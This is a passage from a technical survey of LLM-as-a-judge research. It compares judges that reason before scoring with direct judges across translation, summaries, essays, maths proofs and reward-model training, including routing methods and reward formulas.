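The ordinary models also worked in steps, so these results don't show that a bare score is best. Under the translation prompt, GEMBA-MQM, every model had to list the errors, sort them by type and severity, and base its score on the list. Both V3 and R1 did this, so the English–German figures compare a list of errors with a long trace followed by a list of errors. Perhaps the list already contains the useful part of the reasoning, and the trace mainly gives R1 more chances to add entries that don't belong.

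The summary evaluations come closer to a test of direct scoring. They use G-Eval's prompt, which originally asks only for scores, although Larionov and colleagues describe it as asking for explanations too. As in other comparisons of sibling models, R1 and V3 were trained differently, so the gap between them may not come from reasoning alone. Larionov and colleagues suspect that R1 had too little multilingual data or no specific training for evaluation. They did not test hybrid models, where they expect a smaller gap.

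The gap hardly matters when developers want to know which of two translation systems is better overall, as they often do. This means averaging scores over many sentences, and by that measure every judge in the study picked the better system between 90% and 95% of the time. R1 was right in 90.8% of cases and V3 in 90.4%. Errors on single sentences seem largely to average out, so a developer who only needs to rank systems gains little from R1's long traces, which take more time and money to produce.

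### The same models with and without an explanation

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested bare scores in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. They assembled JUDGE-BENCH from 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items. The ratings cover qualities ranging from the grammar of sentences to the plausibility of a reply in a phone call and the quality of recipes. In their standard prompt, they repeated the human raters' instructions, then told the model to answer with a label and not explain. For nine of their eleven models, they also ran a version that ended with "Let's think step by step" and allowed up to 1,000 tokens.

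Across the 15 sets of graded ratings, GPT-4o's average Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.50 without reasoning and works out to 0.48 with it. Reasoning lowered the correlation on ten sets, left it unchanged on four and raised it only on SummEval, from 0.35 to 0.45. Even that gain may not be real, because about 13% of GPT-4o's SummEval answers were invalid under what appears to be the standard prompt. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced invalid answers with random ones, which would have lowered the correlation for direct scoring.

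The averages for other models also moved little, but the individual results jumped around:

- Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.43 under both prompts. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, however, where the worse answer is written to look attractive, its kappa doubled from 0.46 to 0.92 with reasoning.
- Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.27 to 0.31, largely because of translation. Its correlation on one English–German set went from 0.11 to 0.34.
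- Mixtral 8×7B collapsed on two sets of dialogues, from 0.63 to 0.25 on one and from 0.56 to 0.07 on the other.

Bavaresco and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting does not reliably improve agreement. This supports the cautious version of the case for direct scoring, and it also means that anyone with a particular task should try both prompts on it. The models date from 2024 and none were trained the way R1 was, so the experiment provides no evidence about long traces.

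If a rating is a trained impression, direct judges should be especially well suited to scoring essays. TOEFL11 is a collection of 12,100 essays by learners of English, which experts rated low, medium or high. Quadratic weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa, measures agreement with these ratings and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. GPT-4o mini reached 0.628 when the prompt asked only for a score and 0.621 when it asked for a rationale first, a difference that is not statistically significant. With the same score-only prompt, the reasoning-trained o3-mini and o4-mini reached only 0.440 and 0.447, and their scores varied more from run to run.

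Much of the reasoning models' shortfall came from medium essays that they rated high. Such generous ratings lower kappa, so part of the problem may have been where the models set the boundary between grades. Adding three expert-rated essays to the prompt raised both reasoning models to about 0.54, which fits this explanation, while GPT-4o mini fell to between 0.555 and 0.595. The gap nearly closed under one of the prompts with examples, but GPT-4o mini with no examples and no rationale remained the best judge.

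A written rationale also leaves things out. *Exploring the Utilities of the Rationales from Large Language Models* (Jiao, Choi and Hua, 2025) used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to write rationales for student essays from a 2012 scoring competition. Scoring based on the essays generally agreed better with the human scores than scoring based on the rationales, although the rationales were better for identifying the rare essays that deserved a 0. A judge that reasons before scoring still has the essay in its prompt, but it may rely too much on its rationale.

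### How one explanation narrows the judgment distribution

In the evidence so far, a judge's score is a single number. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, argue that this discards the most useful part of a direct judgment. They compare two ways of getting a score from the judge's probability distribution over possible scores. The mode is the most likely score, and the mean is the weighted average, which was 3.8 for the ferry summary.

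Suppose the direct judge from the ferry example scores two summaries, one with the error "in March" and one with the correct "until March". The judge then scores both again, this time after writing a short explanation for each. In both explanations it writes that the facts match the article and the style is plain, so it misses the error. The probabilities might be as follows.

| Summary and judge | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Mode | Mean |
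|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the error, direct | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 4 | 3.80 |
| Correct, direct | 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.25 |
| With the error, after explaining | 0 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Correct, after explaining | 0 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4 | 4.00 |

When the judge scores directly, its most likely score for both summaries is 4, but its mean score is 0.45 higher for the correct one. The error shifted some probability without changing the most likely score. When the judge explains first, the mean scores tie as well. Each explanation was based on one reading of the summary, and the judge then put nearly all its probability on the score that followed from that reading. Wang and colleagues call this effect sharpening.

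If the explanation had caught the error, as it did when the ferry example first came up, the scores would have been 2 and perhaps 5, a much clearer result than a difference of 0.45 between two means. Sharpening helps when the explanation is right and hurts when it misses something the direct judge partly detected. Experiments are needed to determine which happens more often.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, which was trained for judging) on RewardBench and MT-Bench. The judges scored answers from 1 to 9, and the answer with the higher score won. A judge earned one point for picking the correct winner and half a point for a tie. In the version with reasoning, the prompt asked for a short explanation before the score.

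When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers directly and one at a time, its most likely score (the mode) was the same for both answers in a pair 17% of the time. In those cases, the mean of its score distribution was higher for the better answer 72% of the time, whereas a tie counts as 50% accuracy. Using the mean to break ties therefore adds 0.17 × 22, or about 3.7 points of accuracy, which is nearly all of the improvement that Wang and colleagues measured when they replaced the mode with the mean (from 84.0% to 88.0%).

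They also confirmed that the explanation narrows the distribution of judgments. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's judgment distribution averaged 0.103 without the explanation and 0.039 with it, on scores rescaled to 0–1. On the original 1–9 scale, it fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3.

Direct scoring beat explaining first in 30 of 40 comparisons when the score was the mean of the judge's probability distribution over possible scores. The comparisons covered four models, five sets of items and two ways of scoring (one answer at a time, or both in one prompt). For answers scored one at a time on RewardBench, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 with the mode. Most of the benefit of direct scoring therefore goes to people who use the probabilities.

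### Where the advantage disappears

The small models account for 24 of the 30 wins. When GPT-4o scored one answer at a time on RewardBench, dropping the explanation raised accuracy only from 87.4% to 88.0% with the mean. With the mode, which corresponds to the number GPT-4o prints, dropping the explanation lowered accuracy from 85.1% to 84.0%.

GPT-4o's small advantage from scoring directly also depended on the scale. When the scores ran from 1 to 99, the version with an explanation did better even when the mean was used, by 87.4% to 86.7% on RewardBench and 84.8% to 82.9% on MT-Bench. A limit in OpenAI's service may be part of the cause. It revealed the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens, which on the longer scale left out an average of 10% or more of the direct judge's distribution but less than 1% of the explaining judge's. Llama, whose probabilities were all available, still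 did better without the explanation.

Small models also did worse without the explanation when they picked the better of two answers instead of scoring them. Accuracy on RewardBench, again using the mean, fell from 74.2% to 68.6% for Llama and from 69.7% to 48.8% for Prometheus. On MT-Bench, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, much worse than guessing. Without the explanation, GPT-4o gained 1.9 points on RewardBench but lost 1.4 on MT-Bench.

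Wang and colleagues think that comparing two answers in one prompt requires a more powerful judge, so a small model gains more from working through the comparison than it loses to sharpening. They also found that Prometheus reaches 80.9% on MT-Bench without any explanation if the prompt asks for a score for each answer instead of just a preference. The model can take the first score into account when it produces the second, so the first score serves as a small intermediate step.

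*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also suggests that stronger judges benefit less from writing an explanation. It reports that removing the explanation made most judges' verdicts less consistent. On its harder items, though, a few of the strongest models, including DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly, while Qwen3-30B's consistency got 52% worse. Strong judges may already do internally much of the reasoning that weaker ones have to write down.

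GPT-4o ranked several answers at once more accurately without written intermediate steps, although this task would seem especially to need them. Wang and colleagues had it either rank a whole list directly or compare the answers in pairs first. On RM-Bench, a set of answers with subtle errors and varied styles, it ordered about 69.9% of pairs correctly when ranking directly and about 62.4% when comparing first. On MT-Bench, the figures were 86.8% and 83.7%. The intermediate comparisons were verdicts without reasons, so the experiment tested the effect of working in stages, not of explaining.

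These results all concern short explanations from models without special training in reasoning, with one prompt for each setting. That helps explain why they appear to conflict with the Qwen3 results of Jayarao and colleagues. On RewardBench's maths and programming items, Llama 3.1 8B was 11.7 points more accurate without an explanation when it scored answers one at a time and Wang and colleagues used the mean. Qwen3-4B was 19 points more accurate with its reasoning on. A brief comment on a maths solution can commit the judge to a view without testing it, while a long trace has room to redo the calculation. The sharpening argument therefore applies most clearly to brief comments. These experiments don't show how far it carries over to models like R1.

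### Averaging over several traces

There is an obvious reply to the sharpening argument. One trace gives a narrow distribution, but the judge would write a different trace next time, and averaging over many of them should bring the spread back. In principle this is right. If *x* is the text to be scored, *s* is a possible score and *r* is a trace the judge might write, the judge's full distribution over scores is

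P(s | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(s | x, r)

with the sum taken over all possible traces. A single run shows only P(s | x, r) for the one trace that the judge happened to write. The variance of the full distribution has two parts: the average variance of the score within a trace, and the variance between the mean scores of different traces. Sharpening shrinks the first part, and a single run cannot show the second.

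Wang and colleagues list this as something they did not test. The ferry summaries give an idea of how many tokens it would take. If each trace leads to one definite score and, over many traces, the scores follow the direct judge's distribution, the average difference between the summaries is again 0.45, but it has to be estimated from samples. About 19 traces per summary are needed before the difference is twice its standard error. At 300 tokens a trace, that is roughly 11,400 tokens for both summaries to estimate a difference that the direct judge's probabilities give after one token per summary.

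The calculation assumes that reasoning adds only noise, so it may understate how useful real traces are. A judge whose traces often catch the March error would need far fewer of them. Kim and colleagues found that voting over eight traces raised a judge's score for locating errors in maths solutions by 2.3 points, so a modest number can help. But voting keeps only the most common verdict, and their result doesn't show how well the spread of the traces reflects real doubt.

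A judge's uncertainty can also be estimated from the model's internal activations. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tests linear probes, simple formulas fitted to those activations, to estimate how likely a judgment is to be right. Such estimates are well calibrated if judgments rated 70% likely to be right are right 70% of the time. The probes were better calibrated than estimates from several generations and needed about a tenth of the computation. Reasoning therefore does not necessarily rule out a usable measure of uncertainty, but a probe requires access to the model's activations, just as the mean requires access to its token probabilities. If a commercial model provides neither, uncertainty has to be estimated from repeated runs.

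It also matters whether the spread of a judge's distribution reflects disagreement among human raters. Wang and colleagues tested this on 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several human raters. When GPT-4o scored one answer at a time, the correlation between spread and disagreement was 0.24 without an explanation and 0.21 with one. When it chose between two answers, the figures were 0.27 and 0.19. Direct judgments tracked human disagreement better in both settings, but all four correlations were weak.

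Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, studied the same issue by having models predict how human raters would differ. Across 60 set-ups on three tasks, the kind of reasoning that models such as R1 learn from training on checkable problems made the predictions worse, while ordinary chat models improved when they wrote out a plain chain of thought. That complicates the sharpening argument, which Wang and colleagues built on plain explanations. A narrower distribution over the score token does not have to mean that the model has lost information about how people disagree, since a model can be prompted to predict that disagreement directly. The result for models trained like R1 is more worrying, because their training rewards a single correct answer and many texts that people ask a judge to score don't have one.

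## Which tasks repay the cost of reasoning

The Qwen3 judges that gained most from reasoning were comparing maths solutions and programs. R1 and the models distilled from it, which mostly did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts, were scoring summaries and translations. Both results may hold for the tasks tested. Reasoning may help when the verdict depends on something the judge can work out, such as whether a sum is correct. It may waste tokens or make the verdict worse when the verdict depends on impression or on a fact that the judge either knows or doesn't.

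*Routing and Reasoned Evaluation with Large Language Models* (ICML 2026) reports a similar division. Some models were better at judging structured reasoning tasks, while others were cheaper or better suited to judging creative writing and roleplay. But the view that reasoning helps on checking tasks is easy to fit to results after the fact, because any task on which reasoning helped can be called a checking task. A fair test would compare the same judge with and without reasoning on many kinds of task.

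### One judge, many subjects

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested three Qwen3 models this way. The judges picked the better of two answers on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, a newer set that also covers factual errors and exact instruction-following. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent and the ratio of tokens used with reasoning on to tokens used with it off.

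| Judge | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0 | 78.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0 | 86.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2 | 87.9 | 6.4 |

On all three benchmarks, reasoning produced the largest gains per token in maths and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes made judgments worse. The overall gain therefore depends on a benchmark's mix of tasks. Maths and coding make up 48% of RewardBench, while half of JudgeBench is knowledge questions. Estimates of the gain for a single subject can also be imprecise, since JudgeBench has only 73 coding pairs.

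The token ratio also varied by dataset. For the 4B judge, it was 3.4 on WildGuardMix, a set of safety prompts, and 11.2 on Magpie Ultra, a set of machine-written instructions.

With reasoning off, these judges still wrote a short explanation before the verdict, so the experiment compares a long trace with a short explanation, not with a direct score. Wang and colleagues found that short explanations sometimes lowered accuracy, so part of the gain from a long trace may only make up for that loss.

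Zhang and colleagues give one example of each kind. In the maths example, the task was to find how many times 7 divides 50 factorial. The multiples of 7 up to 50 supply seven factors and 49 supplies one more, which makes eight. Answer B undercounted the contribution of 49, but the judge without reasoning preferred it for its more detailed explanation. With reasoning on, the judge did the calculation and chose A.

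Reasoning was unnecessary on a question about the colour of Mars. One answer gave the cause as iron oxide and the other as copper oxide, and the judge chose correctly with or without reasoning.

The harmful case is a multiple-choice question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to reasoning that widens the question and brings in irrelevant factors, but the printed trace suggests a simpler cause, a factual error. The judge wrongly identified I, a 128 Hz tuning fork, as the right option and marked down the answer labelled as better, which had chosen D. The judge without reasoning preferred the better answer, but it did so because that answer was more detailed and committed to one option. Neither judge seems to have had the correct answer to the question, and more reasoning would not have supplied it.

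### The price of one more correct verdict

Accuracy and token ratios are hard to weigh against each other until they are combined:

tokens per extra correct verdict = extra tokens per judgment / gain in accuracy

Suppose reasoning adds 1,400 tokens to each judgment and raises accuracy by 20 percentage points on maths and 1 point on chat. Each extra correct verdict then takes 1,400 / 0.20 = 7,000 tokens on maths and 140,000 on chat. In a batch of 300 maths pairs and 700 chat pairs, reasoning about every pair takes 1.4 million extra tokens and yields about 67 more correct verdicts. Reasoning about only the maths pairs takes 420,000 extra tokens and yields 60 of those 67.

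The numbers above are invented, but a gap this large can appear even within a single task. *PlaylistEval* (2026) tests judges on very long videos. Raising Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite from minimal to low reasoning increased its accuracy from 51.7% to 59.2% and added 671 tokens per judgment, or about 8,900 for each extra correct verdict. Going from low to high reasoning added another 913 tokens per judgment and increased accuracy by half a point. If that gain is real, each extra correct verdict used about 183,000 tokens. Yet the total cost rose only from $8.26 to $9.50, because the prompts averaged 84,000 tokens. When the material to be judged is that long, even reasoning that barely improves accuracy adds relatively little to the cost.

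Money spent on reasoning could instead go toward a larger model. In the results of Zhang and colleagues, the 4B judge without reasoning beat the 1.7B judge with it, 82.0% to 78.4%, so moving up a size was better than adding reasoning to the 1.7B judge. For the 4B judge, adding reasoning was the better choice, because the 8B judge without reasoning was hardly better than the 4B judge without it and more than 4 points behind the 4B judge with it.

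Many newer models reason by default, so the question is often how much they should reason. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested judges including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on classifying answers as accurate or not. Accuracy was 96.5% at default effort and 96.4% at low effort. On the benchmark's ambiguous items, the figures were 64.2% and 64.5%, so difficulty alone doesn't make an item worth more reasoning. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which has models judge how well AI agents operate a computer, higher effort helped on most measures, but some judges did better with no reasoning than with low effort. *OSWorld-Pro* suggests that a small allowance may cut the reasoning short.

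### Deciding when to reason

If reasoning is worth the extra computation on only some pairs, a judge needs a way to identify them beforehand. Asking the judge doesn't work. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3 models whether they needed to reason about a pair, the models answered yes at least 99.5% of the time.

They built a separate router instead, called RACER. An embedding model turns the question and the two answers into lists of numbers, and a small neural network turns those into a probability of switching reasoning on. For training, they had the judge assess 40,000 pairs in both modes, half of them general and half maths or code, and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. The basic aim is

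maximise: average correctness of the verdicts
subject to: average cost ≤ C

where a judgment without reasoning costs 1, so C = 4 allows four times as many tokens on average. During training, the algorithm puts a price λ on cost and raises it when the router goes over budget. The router then tends to choose reasoning when

expected gain in accuracy > λ × extra cost

In the invented example, someone willing to spend up to 50,000 tokens per extra correct verdict would use the reasoning judge for the maths pairs but not for the chat pairs.

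A router trained on one mix of pairs may meet another in use. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by considering every mix Q that lies within a set distance of the training mix:

maximise: the lowest average correctness over all such Q
subject to: the highest average cost over all such Q ≤ C

Training gives extra weight to pairs with wrong verdicts and to pairs that take the most compute to judge. The weight for correctness is proportional to exp((average correctness − correctness) / τ), where correctness is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. At τ = 1, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a right one, and a smaller τ widens the difference. Reweighting only changes the proportions of pairs already in the training data, so it can't prepare the router for a kind of task that the data lacks.

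Zhang and colleagues trained a router on the safety prompts, where reasoning used 3.4 times as many tokens, and tested it on a set where the ratio was 4.7. The version with a cost margin stayed within budget but was less accurate than the versions without one. They turned the cost margin off for the main benchmarks.

RACER was compared with three earlier routers at a budget of 4. RouterBench-KNN relies on what worked for similar examples, RouteLLM-MF learns from preference data, and M-IRT uses statistical methods developed for exam questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the average cost in brackets.

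| Judge | RACER | M-IRT | RouteLLM-MF | RouterBench-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.2 (3.6) | 71.6 (3.4) | 69.4 (3.8) | 71.3 (2.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.8 (3.4) | 84.3 (2.7) | 84.7 (3.4) | 84.1 (2.5) |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.0 (3.9) | 88.9 (3.4) | 88.2 (4.1) | 86.8 (2.6) |

RACER scores 0.6 to 1.1 points higher than the best competing method. With the 1.7B and 8B judges, it also used more compute than that method, which may explain some of the difference.

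Choosing the right pairs to send to the reasoning model matters much more than which of these routers makes the choice. Zhang and colleagues also paired Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama 8B model distilled from R1. The ordinary model was right 67.3% of the time, and the distilled model 79.9%, at 4.1 times the ordinary model's cost. RACER reached 79.4% at 2.05 times the cost, whereas switching at random reached only 73.0% at 2.4 times. At 2.45 times the cost, RACER reached 80.4%, slightly above the distilled model's accuracy. This is possible only if the ordinary model is right about some pairs that the distilled model gets wrong, so reasoning did harm on a few pairs.

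### Grading proofs

The evidence on whether reasoning helps judges grade mathematical proofs is complicated, even though reasoning should be especially useful there because the task consists entirely of checking.

*Rethinking LLM Judges*, presented at ICLR 2026, compares ways of using five models to grade competition maths. One of its two datasets is IMO-GradingBench, which contains 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems that human experts graded from 0 to 7 (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*). Letting the judge reason freely often made its grades less consistent and didn't significantly change their agreement with the human grades. When the prompt imposed a structure on the reasoning, agreement recovered, and often rose above that of a prompt with no chain of thought. The pattern was strongest for reasoning-optimised models such as DeepSeek-R1.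 R1 writes a reasoning trace whatever the prompt, so its result shows that structuring the reasoning helps, but not whether reasoning is better than none.

The most dependable method was to have the judge compare the student's solution with a reference solution in a single pass. It ranked in the top three on all five models and first on three of them. More elaborate procedures, including debates between models and Chain-of-Verification (in which a model questions its own draft), did worse than simpler ones.

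A reference solution gives the judge less to check. The judge can look for the place where an argument departs from a valid one, instead of working out whether the argument is valid. When the reference is a short final answer, there is hardly anything to check. Luong and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the correct answers to olympiad problems and had it mark 800 attempts, and it agreed with human graders on 791. For proofs, the team still relied on human grades for its main results.

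In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how far model graders were behind experts in October 2026. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, each meant to lower the score by a certain number of points. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7 and agreed at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. The models mostly ran with reasoning on, at high effort where that was adjustable. None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached a kappa of 0.70 when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 when given neither.

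The reference solution didn't help every model. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B graded better without it, because they often failed to follow it and made things up instead. The main comparison shows that long reasoning isn't enough for this task, but we can't tell from it whether long reasoning is worth using, because it has no runs with reasoning off.

Ospanov and colleagues also spent extra computation in two ways. The simple way was to grade each proof 16 times and take the most common grade, which improved agreement by about 5% on average over a single run. They had set the temperature to 0.1, so the 16 runs were probably too alike for voting to do much. The other way, MABGrader, starts by having the model write a justification for every grade from 0 to 7. The same model then acts as a judge and rates how fair a justification is, one at a time, for 16 rounds. After trying each grade once, the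 program picks the one with the highest value of

average rating so far + c × √(2 ln t / N)

where t is the round, N is how often that grade has come up, and c sets how much to favour neglected grades. Compared with the best result from voting, MABGrader raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but left DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 0.66. With 48 proofs, none of these figures is precise. They do suggest that how a grader organises its reasoning can matter more than how much of it there is.

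*Mixture of Graders*, another ICML 2026 paper, applies routing to grading proofs. It compares 13 grading strategies and reports that the best strategy for a problem differed from the best overall strategy in 76% of cases. This is weak evidence for choosing case by case, because the figure would be about 92% if all 13 strategies were equally good and differed only by luck. The results from the paper's trained router are better evidence. The router uses only the problem and the reference solution, and it cut the squared error of the grades by up to 27.8% compared with the best fixed strategy.

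### Results that don't fit

Even on a task that requires checking, such as judging proofs, extra reasoning may help one model and not another. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning from about 2,400 tokens to 10,400 quadrupled the cost but left its agreement with the correct pass-or-fail verdicts at 0.840. Ten of the 200 verdicts changed, and the changes cancelled out. For GPT-OSS-120B, going from minimal to very high effort raised agreement from 0.72 to 0.84. Presumably Gemini, the stronger model, already does the useful checking at its default setting.

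Even on maths, reasoning does not help judges under some conditions. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small judges a question, a reference and a student's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. On maths, where the reference was often a full worked solution, 8 of 13 judges did better with a 10-token verdict than with up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. This fits the third view if the reference left the judges little to work out. The comparison also favoured short verdicts, because the correct label depended only on the final answer and the short prompt told judges to look only at that.

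The result reversed on general tasks, where 8 of the 13 did better with reasoning. Qwen3-4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to. Laddha and colleagues say that such inferences are hard to make in ten tokens. But the judge had the correct option in its prompt and only needed to match it, so the 23-point gain is still puzzling.

They also found that Phi-4-Reasoning was the best of their judges at rating chatbot conversations, a task that should depend most on impressions. The ordinary Phi-4, their best judge of right and wrong answers, came ninth. However, the judges were measured against ratings from two large language models, not people, so a reasoning-trained judge may simply share those models' preferences.

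Checking a summary's facts is a checking task by any definition, yet most of the reasoning models that Larionov and colleagues tested did worse at it than their non-reasoning counterparts. On safety, Jayarao and colleagues found that a written rubric helped their 4B judge more than reasoning did. The third view can explain the safety result only if checking requires something to check against, such as a written policy.

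A good list of things to check can replace the reasoning. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studies clinical notes that leave out something said in the consultation. Judges that looked in the note for each fact on a list did better than judges that assessed the note as a whole, and a rerun of this two-stage check without reasoning showed that the gain had not come from reasoning. Reasoning still helped with finer distinctions. In a small pilot with three labels, a judge without reasoning marked 147 facts as fully present and 3 as absent, and it used the label "partial" only when reasoning was turned on.

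Breaking a judgment into parts does not always improve it. RAND, an American research organisation, found that a single rubric reduced grading error more than elaborate pipelines did, and that splitting up the criteria was consistently worse than simpler approaches.

### An experiment that could decide it

A more specific version of the third view reconciles much of the evidence. Reasoning is worthwhile when the judge has the information it needs to work out the verdict, nobody has already worked it out for the judge, and the model can do so in writing but not otherwise. A rival explanation fits many of the same results. Models such as R1 were trained to reason mainly on maths and code, so they may reason well about those subjects whether or not a particular judgment requires checking. In nearly every benchmark, the maths and code tasks are also the ones that require checking, so Zhang and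 colleagues' results by subject can't separate the two explanations.

An experiment could test whether the gain from reasoning depends on the checking a task requires or on the model's training by keeping the texts fixed and varying how much checking is left. A hybrid model would judge the same maths solutions with and without a worked reference, the same safety pairs with and without the written policy, and the same summaries for factual consistency and for fluency. It would make each judgement with reasoning on, and again with reasoning off and the score first. If the gain depends on checking, it should shrink on maths when the reference is present, grow on safety when the policy is present, and be larger for factual consistency than for fluency. If it depends on training, reasoning should help on maths with or without the reference and do little for safety with or without the policy.

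The sets would have to be large. If reasoning corrects 3% of verdicts and spoils 2%, about 2,000 pairs are needed for the net gain of one point to be twice its standard error. Several models would also be needed, because Gemini and GPT-OSS responded so differently to extra effort. The most informative single condition may be a safety judge that is given the policy and has reasoning switched on, a combination missing from the main results of Jayarao and colleagues.

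## Whether a model has to be trained to judge

DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason by solving problems in maths, coding and logic. When Larionov and colleagues had R1 and V3 rate summaries and translations, R1 did worse. This may be because R1's training mostly rewarded correct solutions rather than good ratings, and not because of the reasoning itself.

If lack of practice is the problem, training a reasoning model to judge should fix it. But training also improves judges that don't reason first, so the most useful comparison is between two judges trained on the same labels, only one of which reasons before its verdict.

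Training alone can have a very large effect. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning off, matched the scores that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b gave to chatbot answers. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.417 before training on such scores to 0.878 afterwards. A difference that large could easily obscure any effect of reasoning.

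### Rewarding the right verdict

In reinforcement learning for judges, every training item comes with a known verdict. Take the correct ferry summary ("until March") and the faulty one ("in March"), with a label recording that the first is better. The judge reads both and writes eight traces, each ending in a verdict. A program gives a trace a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, then compares each trace with its group, using the formula that DeepSeek used for R1. If six of the eight verdicts are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are

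right verdict: (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ +0.58
wrong verdict: (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ −1.73

Each wrong trace therefore counts three times as much in training as each right one. If all eight traces reach the same verdict, every advantage is zero, so the judge learns only from pairs it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

This reward depends only on the verdict, not on the reasons. Suppose one of the six right traces favors the correct summary on the grounds that the other one misstates the repair cost, when both summaries give the cost correctly. The trace still receives +0.58, and training makes the false claim more likely along with everything else in the trace. Bad reasons should become rarer if they often lead to wrong verdicts, but a false reason that doesn't harm the verdict is not penalized.

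*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) tries to close this gap by multiplying the reward for the verdict by a second reward for the rationale. It reports substantial gains on code over an otherwise identical judge trained on verdicts alone. Rewarding only the rationale doesn't work, because the judge starts giving verdicts that contradict its reasoning.

### The same data, with and without reasoning

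The fairest test comes from *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a family of reward models, or judges whose scores are used to train other models. The judge's prompt includes an instruction to sort each question first. For maths, code and other problems that need working out, the judge solves the problem itself before comparing the two answers. For ordinary chat, it writes a weighted list of criteria and applies them.

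Chen, Li and colleagues first trained the judge to imitate about 9,000 traces written by stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then used reinforcement learning on verdicts. They also trained other copies of the same 32B Qwen2.5 model on the same data to give only the verdict. The table shows accuracy in per cent on three sets of answer pairs.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
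|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, verdicts only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Traces, then all data with verdicts only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Traces, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| 9,000 items, verdicts only | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| 9,000 items, with traces | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |

Reasoning added 3.8 points on the full data and 2.6 on the small set, and the judge trained on 9,000 traces beat the direct judge trained on the full data. Most of the gain came from RMB, though, and on RewardBench it was half a point or less.

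The reasoning judges also learned from more information, because a trace written by o3 contains much more than a verdict. The second row partly controls for this. That judge was trained on the same traces and then trained to give verdicts without reasoning, and it gained only 0.4 points. So the benefit seems to depend on writing out the reasoning for each new pair, unless the later training erased what the judge had learned from the traces.

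Reinforcement learning on verdicts also helped without training on another model's reasoning traces. It raised the 32B model's RewardBench average from 85.8 to 89.5, about two thirds of the full method's improvement. Chen, Li and colleagues call it insufficient on its own. That seems harsh, although accuracy on easy chat pairs fell from 95.8 to 92.5.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, compared smaller judges. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 100,000 answer pairs that GPT-4 had scored. The direct versions learned to reproduce the scores, while JudgeLRM learned to reason by reinforcement learning, with a more detailed reward:

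- 1 point for the right format
- 2 points for putting the answers in the right order, or −1.5 for the wrong order
- up to 1 point for scores close to GPT-4's
- 0.2 points if the order is right and the gap between the two scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's

If GPT-4 scored the two answers 4 and 8, a judge that also gives 4 and 8 receives a reward of 4.2, and one that gives 8 and 4 receives −0.5. Scores of 5 and 8 receive 3.6, while scores of 3 and 9 receive 3.8 because of the last rule. The reward is therefore slightly higher for exaggerating a difference than for understating it.

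On PandaLM, a test with human verdicts of win, tie or loss, JudgeLRM had an F1 of 72.1 at 3B and 75.1 at 7B, compared with 66.1 and 68.0 for the direct judges and 72.5 for R1. R1 agreed with the human verdicts slightly more often than the 7B JudgeLRM did (78.7% against 78.3%), but it is almost a hundred times larger. Training a model to judge can evidently make up for a large difference in size. When the researchers added a small reward for longer reasoning, F1 fell to 71.3, so longer traces are not necessarily better.

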